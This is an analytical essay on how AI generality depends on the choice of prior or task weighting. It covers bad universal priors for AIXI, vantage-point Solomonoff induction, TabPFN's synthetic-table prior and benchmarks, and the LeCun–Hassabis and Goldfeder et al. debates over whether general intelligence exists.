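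The choice of programming language is a worse problem for systems that act than for those that only predict. AIXI is a theoretical agent that assigns every computable environment a Solomonoff-style weight and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a bad choice of language can make AIXI follow almost any fixed pattern of behaviour, such as doing nothing.

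Leike and Hutter give a high weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent does nothing, but never gives it another reward once it does anything else. As long as the agent does nothing, this environment looks exactly like the normal ones, so the agent never gets evidence against it. With rewards between 0 and 1, they can set the weights so that the agent expects less than 0.01 from any other action. It then keeps doing nothing for as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. In another of their examples, AIXI follows a fixed pattern of predicting every third bit correctly and getting the others wrong, so it does worse than a coin toss.

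A generality score with Solomonoff-style weights has the same weakness. For any agent, we can choose a language that gives a weight of 0.99 to an environment where the agent's first action leads to no reward forever and every other first action leads to full reward forever. The agent then scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. Rankings can therefore reverse as they did with the chess engine and the all-rounder, even though these weights are supposed to be universal.

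Leike and Hutter also prove that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. If one agent earns more reward in some environment, there is another environment that rewards the other agent for acting differently. So unless two agents always earn the same, the first scores higher under some language and the second scores higher under another. For agents with a fixed lifetime, there is a language under which all agents tie. It scrambles the agent's actions with random bits before they can affect anything, so the no-free-lunch result holds again under a universal prior.

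These languages are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that we should regard them as unnatural. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural programming language. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to find one by considering how easily each machine simulates the others, but the stable distribution he was looking for doesn't exist. Another idea is to accept only languages with short interpreters to and from some reference language. Leike and Hutter reply that this only moves the choice to the reference language. This rule may also exclude little, since in the example with the 0.01 threshold, running the ordinary language on the rigged one takes at most seven extra bits.

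### Fixing the language by what the observer has

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that no language is simplest in an absolute sense. They propose starting from the information an observer already has, which they call the observer's *vantage point*. The text of *Hamlet*, for instance, takes many pages to write out, but a short command is enough for someone with an internet connection, and the title is enough for someone who has memorised the play. A program is *accessible* if it is short for someone who can use this background information. The information can include interpreters for other languages, so an observer who has a better language available can use it without making the program much longer.

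Let *q* be the background information, and let *M*^q be Solomonoff's predictor when its programs can look things up in *q*. A rival predictor, μₚ, has the code *p*. Write *L* for the total log loss on the data *x*. Their main result, Theorem 3, implies

$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\;\le\;MI^q(p:x)+c,\qquad MI^q(p:x)=\log_2\frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)}$$

where *M*^(p,q) can look things up in both *p* and *q*. The quantity *MI* is the number of bits that the rival's code contributes to predicting the data, beyond what *q* already contributes. The constant *c* depends only on the reference computer. In words, a rival can beat *M*^q by more than a constant only to the extent that its code contains extra information about the data.

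The proof has three steps. First, a predictor that can look up *p* can run it, so its loss is at most a constant above the rival's. Second, giving that predictor *q* as well raises its loss by at most another constant. Third, the difference in loss between a predictor with both *p* and *q* and one with only *q* is *MI*, by definition.

Suppose the data are the results of 1,000 future football matches, each as unpredictable as a coin toss given today's information. A program that contains all the results loses nothing, while *M*^q loses about 1,000 bits. This is consistent with the theorem because the program's code contains 1,000 bits of information about the matches. But nobody can write that program on purpose, and Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a short program can't be expected to generate such information, even with random numbers. If a rival program's code instead contains a million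 random digits unrelated to football, they don't improve its predictions. The ordinary mixture bound would still include their full length, but *MI* excludes them.

They also use this to answer the question about the nineteen numbers. From an ordinary vantage point, it is easy to write a program that selects *f*₁ given only that 4 maps to 4. A program that selected *f*₂ that early would have to contain information equivalent to the other observations.

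### Whether the choice has gone away

Formally, the predictor still depends on the choice of language. Ebtekar and colleagues note that when the background information *q* is finite, their predictor is classical Solomonoff induction in a different language, with the information built in. If a manual in *q* describes a device that computes *x*³ − 4*x*² − 6*x* + 9, then *f*₂ may be the accessible function.

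Choosing a language based on what information a person or a computer has seems better than choosing one because it looks natural. What information they have is largely a matter of fact, while nobody can look up which language is simplest. Having a manual that describes the cubic is also a sensible reason to expect 9.

Some choices remain even when the facts are clear. According to Ebtekar and colleagues, the engineer who builds an AI system effectively determines what information it can use, so the system doesn't choose its own vantage point. The engineer also decides how to arrange the information. An address for one file among a billion takes about 30 bits, while a file at the front of the storage might need only a few. The difference is trivial for a large dataset but could decide the answer for the nineteen numbers. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest choosing the reference computer as a *Schelling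 point*, an option that people can settle on because they expect others to settle on it too.

The forecast also depends on whether past data count as background or as part of the sequence. Suppose the last million bowls were tasty. A predictor that has been forecasting from the start will now give almost no probability to a bad bowl. A predictor that starts today, with the same record stored in *q*, has a guarantee that covers today's forecast alone, including against the very short program that outputs "bad". It must therefore keep the probability of a bad bowl above a fixed minimum, however long the record is. Ebtekar and colleagues recommend continuous learning for keeping the total loss low and starting afresh for a separate guarantee on each new problem, so someone still has to decide which goal matters more.

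The theorem also justifies a prior, but a generality score needs a task distribution. A hospital and a shipping company have different records and would find different programs accessible. Accepting the theorem doesn't commit either one to using the other's weights to judge whether a system is general, or to treating accessible tasks as the ones worth counting.

### Limits of the guarantee

Theorem 3 applies only to log loss, which lets an uncertain predictor hedge. If each forecast must be a plain "tasty" or "bad", there is a sequence on which *M*^q is wrong every time. On that sequence, either "always tasty" or "always bad" is right at least half the time, though neither program contains any information about the sequence. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that no program with access to *q* alone could generate this sequence, so it is unlikely to occur naturally. They hope to extend the theorem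 to other kinds of loss but haven't yet.

The theorem also applies only to predicting sequences that the predictor doesn't influence, so it doesn't solve Leike and Hutter's problem of an agent that never finds out what would happen if it acted differently. They suggest more exploration, but warn that an agent might then have to try actions it expects to be very harmful or dangerous.

A more basic limit is that no computer can run Solomonoff induction, because it would have to determine what every program will eventually output, including programs that run forever without producing anything more. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 that no cleverer method can avoid the difficulty. Suppose an eater forecasts each bowl with some computable method, and the cook can run the same method. Every night the cook runs it and makes the kind of bowl to which it gives a lower probability, or either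 kind if the probabilities are equal. The eater then loses at least one bit every morning, while a program that copies the cook predicts perfectly. Therefore, no computable method can keep its total loss within a fixed number of bits of every computable predictor's loss.

A computer can run a time-limited version of Solomonoff induction, which tries all programs in parallel and gives less time to longer ones. In the version Ebtekar and colleagues describe, a program of *n* bits gets a 2^(−n) share of the computing time, so a 100-bit program would run about 10³⁰ times slower than on its own. They don't propose this as a practical method, but they point to evidence that modern neural networks roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. For example, researchers have trained networks on the output of random programs so that the networks learn to predict new sequences in a similar way.

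Sterkenburg doubts that such comparisons explain much. He argues that any method a computer can run counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction under some choice of language and time limit. Every such approximation also loses the universal guarantee that made the original attractive. Specifying a vantage point answers part of this objection, because it fixes the language. But nobody can calculate what *M*^q would predict for a real network's vantage point, so it is hard to check how close the network's predictions come. Sterkenburg advises designers to think hard about which bias their learner has or should have, and which data that bias suits.

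## TabPFN, a specialist trained on a task distribution its designers wrote down

TabPFN is a neural network that makes predictions from tables. Its designers wrote a program that generates the kinds of problems they expected it to face, whereas designers of neural networks seldom write down what those problems are. For example, a hospital might have a table with one row per patient and columns for age, blood pressure and whether the patient came back within a month. TabPFN estimates the missing last entry for new patients from the rest of the table. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) describe its second version in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, published in *Nature*. Some of them work at Prior Labs, the company that now develops TabPFN.

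### How synthetic tables become a prior

The program first chooses the table's size and complexity. It then generates a random causal graph, a set of points joined by arrows that never form a loop. For each row of the table, it puts random numbers into the points that no arrow leads to and passes them along the arrows. Each arrow applies a randomly chosen operation, such as a small neural network or a decision tree, and adds some noise. The program picks one point as the target, the column to predict, and other points as the remaining columns, so a column may affect the target, be affected by it or be unrelated to it. Finally, the program makes the table messier by distorting scales, rounding values and deleting entries.

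The number of points in a graph follows a log-uniform distribution, so a graph is as likely to have 10 to 20 points as 100 to 200, if the settings allow both. Any particular small size is therefore more likely than any particular large one, which is a mild simplicity bias.

TabPFN itself is a transformer. During training, it receives a table in which some rows have no label, and it gives a probability to each possible value of the missing labels. Training adjusts the network to reduce its average log loss,

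$$\mathbb{E}_{D\sim p}\big[-\log q(y_{\text{test}}\mid x_{\text{test}},D_{\text{train}})\big]$$

where *p* is the distribution of tables that the program generates, *D*_train is the labelled part of a table and *q* is the network's forecast for an unlabelled row. Each network saw about 130 million tables, which took two weeks on eight graphics cards.

Training pushes the network towards the answers Bayes' rule would give, although nobody programs the rule into it. Suppose the tables are about oatmeal, and smell decides the labels in 80% of them and temperature in the other 20%. In one table, every hot bowl so far reeked and was bad, every cold bowl smelled fine and was tasty, and the next bowl is cold and reeking. Both rules fit the earlier bowls, so the next bowl is bad in 80% of tables like this one. A forecast of 80% has an average log loss of 0.72 bits, compared with 1 bit for 50% and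 0.92 bits for 95%. The network therefore does best by forecasting 80%, which is what Bayes' rule gives for a prior of 80% and 20%. If the program had labelled every row by tossing a coin, the same training would have taught the network to always answer 50%.

The task distribution used in training thus becomes the learner's prior. After training, the network's parameters stay fixed. It processes a new table's labelled and unlabelled rows together and makes all its predictions in a single pass. TabPFN is therefore a trained system that acts as a learner, and *Tabular ML is entering a new benchmark era* points out that anyone who tests it is testing one fixed model.

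The match with Bayes' rule is only approximate. *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior* (Zhao, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which several models of this kind made forecasts that no single probability distribution could have produced.

Real data also influenced the prior. Hollmann and colleagues chose the program's settings by trying random ones and keeping those that worked best on a collection of real datasets, separate from the ones they used for the final test. Only Prior Labs knows exactly what the distribution is. Zhao and colleagues had to leave TabPFN out of their comparison of several such models' priors because its training code isn't public.

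### The results in *Nature*

For 20 years the best methods for tables had mostly been gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Hollmann and colleagues compared TabPFN with three popular versions of this method, including CatBoost and XGBoost, and with several older learners. The comparison used 29 datasets that required predicting a category and 28 that required predicting a number, all with at most 10,000 rows and 500 columns.

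When the task was to predict a category, TabPFN's designers measured how reliably each method ranked cases that belong to a category above cases that don't. They rescaled the scores so that the best method on each dataset got 1 and the worst got 0. With default settings, TabPFN averaged 0.939 and CatBoost, the strongest rival, averaged 0.752. Four hours of tuning raised CatBoost to 0.822, still below the score TabPFN reached in 2.8 seconds. AutoGluon, a program that tunes and combines many kinds of model, reached 0.914 in four hours.

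The scoring may exaggerate these gaps, because the worst method gets 0 even if it is only slightly worse than the best. CatBoost also won on some of the datasets. When the task was to predict a number, TabPFN's lead over CatBoost was smaller (0.923 to 0.872), and it needed five minutes of tuning to beat AutoGluon. TabPFN was also slow to use. With 10,000 labelled rows and 10 columns, one prediction took 0.2 seconds, compared with 0.0002 seconds for CatBoost.

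The training tables had at most 2,048 labelled rows and 160 columns, and some of the real tables were much larger. The network could therefore generalize somewhat beyond the distribution its designers wrote down. But Hollmann and colleagues advised using other methods for tables with more than 10,000 rows and for numerical targets that change very abruptly.

### Changing the prior to fit more tables

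Prior Labs has since raised the size limits and added new kinds of table to the prior. The figures below come mainly from its papers *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) and *TabPFN-3* (2026).

| Version | Largest tables | Main additions to the prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TabPFN (2023) | 1,000 rows, 100 columns | – |
| TabPFN v2 (January 2025) | 10,000 rows, 500 columns | Numerical targets, categories, missing entries |
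| TabPFN-2.5 (November 2025) | 50,000 rows (later 100,000), 2,000 columns | More varied causal models |
| TabPFN-3 (May 2026) | 1 million rows with 200 columns, or 1,000 rows with 20,000 | Change over time, spatial patterns, cases outside the range of the labelled rows, up to 160 classes |
| TabPFN-3.5 (September 2026) | 1 million rows, 6,000 columns | Cases from new groups, wide tables, columns with very many categories |

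The larger sizes also required changes to the network. TabPFN-3, for example, compresses each row into a single list of numbers before comparing rows, which saves a lot of computation. Other changes were only to the prior. TabPFN-2.5 did badly on rapidly oscillating curves, so Prior Labs put better wave-like functions into the generator, and TabPFN-3 did well on those curves.

Change over time is a harder problem. Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IID*, imagine two people with the same table of transactions. Alice looks for fraud among past transactions, so she can test a learner on randomly chosen rows. Bob wants to stop fraud in new transactions, so he has to train on earlier rows and test on later ones. The *Nature* version's prior uses the same causal model to generate a table's labelled and unlabelled rows, which suits Alice's task but not Bob's. Helli, Schnurr and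 colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, had already tried to address this in the earlier version by having a second causal model gradually change the first. TabPFN-3 also has causal models that change over time.

Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues argue in *Shaping the Prior* (2026) that standard priors still generate tables that are too regular. For instance, the *Nature* version deletes entries completely at random, whereas a hospital test result is often missing because the doctor saw no reason to order the test. Their prior includes missing entries that depend on other values in the row, and columns that predict the label well in the labelled rows but suggest the wrong label in the rest. With the same network and computing budget, this prior gave better results on real tables, especially irregular ones.

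The most realistic prior isn't always the best. Türkmen, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evaluating Data Priors for Tabular Foundation Models*, trained the same small network on 11 priors and tested it on 16 real datasets. The nine synthetic priors had average scores between 0.833 and 0.866, where 0.5 is chance. A prior made from real datasets, using their original target columns, came last at 0.781. Picking the target column at random raised this to 0.844, probably because the network then trained on more varied problems. One synthetic prior had the highest average score, another had the best average rank, and a third, well behind both on average, was the best on four datasets. So even among sensible priors, which one is best depends on the datasets and on how the evaluator combines the results.

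### How the later versions compare

The most widely used test is *TabArena*, which Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built from 51 datasets chosen from 1,053. It covers only small and medium-sized tables with randomly chosen test rows, which is the kind of problem Alice has. Prior Labs reports that the strongest variant of TabPFN-3.5 ranks first of 89 methods there. The standard version is 84 points ahead of Google's TabFM on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to winning about 62% of comparisons.

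Purucker and colleagues tested such models on a wider range of tables. Their 142 datasets included some where the test rows come later than the training rows (Bob's problem) or from groups missing from the training data, such as a new hospital. Three pretrained table models, one of them TabPFN-2.6, did well on tables of up to 100,000 rows but fell behind older methods on larger tables and on new groups. At first they also seemed weak on data that change over time, but 57% of those datasets had more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the others. Once Purucker and colleagues accounted for size, the effect of time was no longer statistically significant.

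Results for TabPFN-3 on large tables conflict. Prior Labs tested it on 13 datasets it chose itself, with up to a million rows, and found that it beat boosted trees tuned for eight hours. On the 22 largest datasets in *Beyond IID*, it was far behind the best older methods. The two comparisons used different datasets and different rivals, with tuned neural networks included only in the second. Several of the people behind *Beyond IID* work at Prior Labs, and two of them helped develop TabPFN-3, so commercial loyalty doesn't explain the difference.

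According to Prior Labs, TabPFN-3.5 ranks first overall on the same 142-dataset benchmark, though tuned neural networks still lead on large tables, data from new groups and data that changes over time. On tables with up to 100,000 rows, it matches the best methods on the last two. But for some of the grouped datasets, Prior Labs gave its models the column identifying each row's group, which the benchmark normally removes. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this change in procedure.

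Comparisons in medicine are mixed. Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026) give their finding in the title of their paper, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 beats XGBoost on datasets about diabetes (0.842 to 0.828) and heart disease (0.901 to 0.885), but loses on MIMIC (0.792 to 0.819) and eICU (0.759 to 0.792), two large collections of intensive-care records.

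A better prior can't fix every failure. In *Statistically Indistinguishable, Operationally Distinct*, Klein and Hoffart made pairs of databases in which one follows the rules of the system that produced it and the other breaks them. The values in single columns and in pairs of columns have almost the same distributions in both databases, differing by less than 0.02. A classifier that relies on those distributions can therefore be right at most (1 + 0.02)/2 = 51% of the time. TabPFN and XGBoost were both right 50.1% of the time. Adding information about how records relate to each other closed most of the gap.

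### One form of task in many fields

TabPFN does one kind of task, but people in nearly every field need that task done. Prior Labs counts more than 200 published applications, and *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reviews the use of such models in lending. In a physics example, Hollmann and colleagues gave TabPFN the positions of 1,000 photons that had passed through two slits, and it predicted the whole pattern of light in 1.2 seconds.

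Whether this makes it general depends on how an evaluator spreads the weights. Suppose there are three fields (medicine, finance and physics) and four forms of task in each: predicting from a table, summarising a document, describing an image and writing a program. A table predictor scores 0.9 on the three table tasks and 0 on everything else. A medical assistant scores 0.7 on the four medical tasks and 0 on everything else. These are their average scores under three sets of equal weights:

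| Tasks that count | Table predictor | Medical assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Table prediction in all three fields | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| All four forms of task in medicine | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| All twelve tasks | 0.23 | 0.23 |

An evaluator who gives weight to tasks from many fields, all in the form of table prediction, will call TabPFN general and the assistant narrow. The verdict reverses if the weight is spread over many forms of task within a single field. Benchmarks like *TabArena* use table prediction tasks from many fields, so a high rank there is evidence only of breadth across fields.

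There is a good argument against giving TabPFN much credit for the number of fields it covers. The *Nature* version turns every entry into a number and doesn't use column names, so it would make the same predictions for a table of patients and a table of loans if they contained the same numbers. Counting medicine and finance separately may therefore count one skill more than once, like splitting chess into openings, middlegames and endgames. TabPFN also won on some medical tables and lost on others, which suggests that a table's field is a poor guide to whether TabPFN will do well.

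On the other hand, tables from different fields usually don't contain the same numbers. They differ in size, noise, missing values and other respects, and a learner that handles these differences is more useful than one that works only on loan data. Breadth across fields matters most to someone choosing a tool to analyse a table. Someone worried about what a system could do without supervision would care more about the forms of task it can handle, because TabPFN can't write a program or carry out a plan in any field.

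Counting forms is also difficult, because people can turn many problems into tables. To forecast sales, for example, they can add columns for the date and the season and ask TabPFN to fill in next month's figure. A version of TabPFN-3 adapted to forecasting came second on a forecasting benchmark, and the standard TabPFN-3.5 has since beaten that version without special training. In *The Illusion of Replacement*, Rezaee (2026) notes that similar conversions let TabPFN compete with well-tuned specialist networks on graphs, and treats it as a general-purpose learner that happens not to use language. An evaluator who counts forecasting and graphs as separate forms will find TabPFN broader than an evaluator who counts them all as filling in a column.

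## LeCun, Hassabis and whether humans are general

An evaluator can count sales forecasting and medical prediction as one task or two, and has the same freedom when judging a person. People can learn to nurse, lay bricks or play the violin, so many definitions of AGI use the human mind as the standard of generality. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, attacked this practice in The Information Bottleneck's *EP20*, a podcast episode published in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said there is no such thing as general intelligence, because human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* discusses an earlier talk in Paris in which he made a similar point.

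Chess was one of LeCun's examples. Playing it well means exploring a huge tree of possible moves, and people don't have the memory for that. Machines therefore beat them easily, though robots still can't do what any cat can.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk agreed, writing only "Demis is right", according to Webull.

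Hassabis conceded that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree in the distribution it is learning. But he said that brains and today's large AI models are approximate Turing machines, and that in theory such an architecture can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, which can carry out any calculation that any program can. Hassabis also found it amazing that people invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

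LeCun and Hassabis were thinking of different tasks. LeCun was asking how well people play chess compared with the best possible player, and how well machines move around in the physical world, while Hassabis was asking what people can invent. Humans get a low generality score if most of the weight is on searching through moves, but the highest of any known animal if it is on inventing games and aircraft. LeCun's choice of tasks has stayed much the same. When Musk announced in November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied that there weren't even fully self-driving cars yet, according to the Telugu news outlet Andhrajyothy.

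### Every function and every program

Both men also have a more abstract standard of generality, and neither standard is much use for comparing systems.

LeCun bases his argument on counting functions, and illustrates it with the optic nerve. The nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, it can carry 2^1,000,000 patterns, or about 10^301,030. A yes-or-no question about what someone sees, such as whether there is a cat, is a function that gives one answer for each pattern, so there are 2^(10^301,030) such functions. A brain with 10^14 connections, each described by 32 bits, has at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) possible states, and can't represent more functions than that. The share of these functions that it can represent is therefore practically zero.

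The calculation is correct, but a computer with a million times the brain's storage would also have a share of practically zero, and so would a mosquito. By this standard no physical system is noticeably more general than any other. The count also gives every function the same weight, as the no-free-lunch theorem does, even though nearly all of these functions assign "cat" or "no cat" at random and nobody is worse off for being unable to compute them.

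Another of LeCun's examples is more convincing, because it compares two learners on one task. He imagines a device that shuffles the signals from the million optic nerve fibres in some fixed way before they reach the brain, without losing any information. A simple neural network with no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours would learn from shuffled pictures exactly as well as from ordinary ones. A person would probably never see properly through the device, since the brain's wiring relies on neighbouring fibres carrying signals from neighbouring parts of the scene. So human vision has a strong inductive bias, which helps because real scenes aren't shuffled.

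Hassabis's standard has the opposite fault of being too broad. Any programmable computer is an approximate Turing machine in his sense, even a 1980s home computer, which nobody would call a general intelligence.

His claim also conflates computing a function with learning it. For any learner that a computer can run, Putnam's cook can follow a program that defeats it by always making the kind of bowl the learner thinks less likely. If the brain is an approximate Turing machine, some computable sequence defeats it in the same way. A patient person with enough paper could still work out that sequence if given the cook's program. So people can plausibly run any program, even though they can't learn every program from its output.

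LeCun and three colleagues answered Hassabis two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny confusing universal intelligence with general intelligence. They take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in all computable environments, as in Legg and Hutter's measure, and general intelligence, in Hassabis's sense, to mean being able to adapt to any computable task given time and resources. They think humans have neither. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing-complete, and argue that even if brains are, limits on memory, time and attention mean people can solve only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

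That is a fair reply to an argument that assumes unlimited resources. But people who ask whether a system is general usually want to know how many *useful* things it can learn in a realistic time, and neither the number of functions nor Turing-completeness measures that.

### An earlier exchange

François Chollet and Eliezer Yudkowsky had much the same argument in 2017. In his essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet argued against the idea that an AI able to improve itself would quickly become vastly more intelligent than people. One of his premises was that general intelligence doesn't exist. He cited the no-free-lunch theorem and concluded that intelligence makes sense only in relation to particular problems. In his view, humans are specialised in the problem of being human, just as octopuses are specialised in the problem of being octopuses.

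Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, replied that the theorem averages over all possible problems, whereas the real world is highly ordered. On the problems found in an ordered world, one mind can be far more general than another. Humans have walked on the Moon because they can solve a much wider range of problems than octopuses can.

Yudkowsky is right that the theorem allows one system to dominate another on a smaller set of problems. But order alone doesn't determine which biases will work, as the copying rule and the cubic formula showed.

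The Moon landing is better evidence than the general appeal to order. Humans did not evolve to build rockets, so abilities that evolved for one set of tasks must have carried over to a very different set. This is evidence that the tasks people care about share structure, and that human brains have a bias that fits that structure. It doesn't show that humans are better than other animals at everything. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation, which bats do far better than people.

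Chollet's premise also gives little support to his conclusion. Even if intelligence is always relative to a set of tasks, an AI could improve very fast at a set that includes designing chips, writing software and doing AI research, which is the sort of improvement that people worried about an intelligence explosion have in mind. Whether it would happen depends on how hard those tasks are and how much progress on one helps with the others, and we can't infer either from a theorem about all possible problems.

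Chollet's 2019 definition still made intelligence relative to a scope of tasks, but he no longer claimed that general intelligence doesn't exist. Instead, he called human intelligence general in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues regard that phrase as a contradiction. But people call a store or a hospital general without expecting it to stock or treat everything, so "general" can arguably have limits here too.

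### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as the goal of AI research. They sort existing definitions by whether a system must already be able to do tasks or must be able to learn them, and by which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. They say a good definition must set a goal that is feasible, at least in theory. It must also be internally consistent, so the word "general" can only be used for intelligence that is actually general, and it must provide a clear way to measure progress.

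They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible because it covers all computable environments, and no system with finite resources could do well in so many. They reject a definition based on the versatility of a well-educated adult as inconsistent because human thinking isn't general. They object that testing OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", would require an ever-growing list of benchmarks.

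Under the first two conditions, a definition that covers every task is infeasible, and one that covers only some tasks isn't really general and so counts as inconsistent. No definition of general intelligence could meet both conditions unless "general" may mean "general over a stated set of tasks". Majumdar's definition uses the word in this sense. Goldfeder and colleagues don't consider this sense, and the verdicts on individual definitions mostly follow from how they read "general".

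Their own proposal is *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI). An SAI system can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how fast it learns new tasks. They expect progress to come from self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data, and from world models, which predict how a situation will develop and so let a system plan.

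Judging generality by what a system can learn, rather than by what it can already do, has advantages. A system that can pick up any of a thousand skills in a day doesn't need to have them all at once, just as someone with the talent to become a surgeon or a violinist needn't train as both. The system also gets credit for coping with tasks that nobody thought to put in a benchmark.

An evaluator who measures learning speed instead of performance still has to choose tasks and decide how much weight each one gets. Suppose one system learns a new board game in 1 hour and a new laboratory procedure in 20, while another takes 6 hours for either. With equal weights, the first system averages 10.5 hours and the second 6, so the second adapts faster. If board games get 90% of the weight, the first system's average falls to 2.9 hours and it adapts faster.

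Learning speed wouldn't distinguish systems at all if every logically possible task counted. The no-free-lunch theorem is about learners, so it applies more directly to SAI than to definitions based on what a trained system can already do. SAI avoids this problem by counting only tasks that humans can do or that have some utility. Goldfeder and colleagues added the word "utility" to exclude an endless supply of useless tasks, but they leave its definition to others and call the choice largely separate from their argument. Treating it as separate seems wrong, because whoever defines utility decides which tasks count. The restriction to useful tasks also undermines their case against the definitions they reject, since it would make most of those feasible as well.

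### The theorem and the energy budget

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a completely general system is impossible because of the no-free-lunch theorem and because energy is finite. They present the second reason as another way of putting the first. A system that uses its energy to learn a few tasks should outperform one that spreads the same energy over infinitely many, because each task's share shrinks towards zero as the number of tasks grows.

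The no-free-lunch theorem and the energy argument are separate. The theorem's proof doesn't involve energy, and learners would still tie when averaged over all problems even if they all had unlimited computing power. The energy argument doesn't depend on that average. If it is sound, it applies even to a system that has to learn only chess and rain forecasting in a perfectly orderly world.

The theorem doesn't support the energy argument either. When all problems are weighted equally, a specialist gains nothing on average. With unequal weights, the theorem allows a specialist to beat a generalist, but also a generalist to beat every specialist at the specialist's own task. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that good performance requires assumptions about the problems, but one assumption can suit many problems. For example, the assumption that neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same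 object helps with reading X-rays, sorting parcels and driving.

So the energy argument has to be judged on its own. As stated, it assumes that every task gets an equal share of the budget. But a system could spend half its budget on the first task, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third and so on, leaving some for each of infinitely many tasks. The argument does hold if each task needs a minimum amount of energy of its own. If the budget is 100 units and each task needs at least 5, no system can learn more than 20 tasks. This limit rules out a system that masters every task but still allows one that masters many.

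The list can be longer when the tasks have more in common. Suppose each of ten tasks takes 40 units to learn from scratch, and 35 of those units go toward skills that all ten require, such as reading and arithmetic. Ten separate specialists need 400 units in total, while one system that learns all ten needs 35 + 10 × 5 = 85. If only 100 units are available, the single system is the only way to get all ten tasks done.

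Somebody who cares about only one of the ten tasks could spend all 100 units on it, and might do better at it than the generalist. This is the strongest form of the claim that specialisation wins, and it is nearly a truism, because the best result possible when aiming at one goal is at least as good as the best possible when aiming at nine others too. But the best system for the task need not be narrow. Somebody who wants the best possible protein folder can use any training that helps, and if training on other tasks helps, the best system will be able to do those tasks too.

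Learning other tasks is most likely to help when a system is limited by data rather than energy. A hospital with records for 1,000 patients can't improve its predictions indefinitely by running its computers for longer. TabPFN's practice on synthetic tables helps it most in cases like this. Goldfeder and colleagues say that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, but can hurt when they compete for the model's capacity, an effect researchers call *negative transfer*. Researchers have to test each case to find out which effect is larger.

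### Specialists against general-purpose models

The paper's main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that made a dramatic advance in predicting protein structures. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that an AI for folding both proteins and laundry would be unlikely to match it. The choice of laundry favors their argument, since it has little to do with proteins. Breadth did help on more closely related tasks. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, is still a specialist by most people's standards, but it predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules as well as how they fold, and it was more accurate than many earlier tools built for just one of those tasks.

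Rezaee has collected much wider evidence for specialists, from 186 papers on nine kinds of data, including tables, graphs, time series and proteins. Specialist architectures have useful assumptions built in. For example, a network for graphs gives the same answer regardless of the order in which the points are listed. Rezaee asks whether a language model can get the same benefit when it receives the data as text.

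Language models did well in some settings, notably when there were very few examples to learn from, but Rezaee finds no evidence that they can replace specialists in general. In one study, researchers gave the same model the same task on the same graph, written out in different ways. Accuracy varied by between 5 and 62 percentage points, depending on the task. In another, researchers removed the language model from three well-known forecasting models built around one. The stripped-down versions were far smaller and up to a thousand times faster, and they forecast as well or better. Some other impressive results may be due to memory, because the training text could have included the test data.

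People working separately on proteins, tables and chemistry have also ended up adding structural information back to their language models. This is good evidence that text alone wasn't enough, at least for the models they had at the time.

Rezaee has a strict notion of replacement, however. If a chatbot forecasts sales by writing code that calls XGBoost, he counts this as *orchestration*, because XGBoost did the calculation. That distinction is right for someone asking whether specialist methods are obsolete. But a shopkeeper who asked for a forecast got it from one system, and will see no reason to exclude XGBoost's part when judging what that system can do. Rezaee also counts TabPFN as general-purpose, so its wins over language models don't show that narrow systems are better.

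In mathematics, general-purpose models have done much better. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, both built for mathematics, solved four of the six problems. People first translated the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them. A year later, a version of Gemini, the company's general-purpose model, solved five of six problems in plain English within the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours. General-purpose models have since proved results that mathematicians had sought for decades.

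This is hard to reconcile with a simple claim that specialists win, but it isn't a clean test. Google DeepMind had given that version of Gemini extra training in mathematical reasoning and a collection of good solutions, so it was a generalist with some specialist training. The budgets were probably unequal too, because a company can afford to spend far more on a model that millions of people will use for many kinds of tasks than on one that only solves olympiad problems. The energy argument compares systems with the same budget, but in practice a system's generality can be a reason to give it a bigger one.

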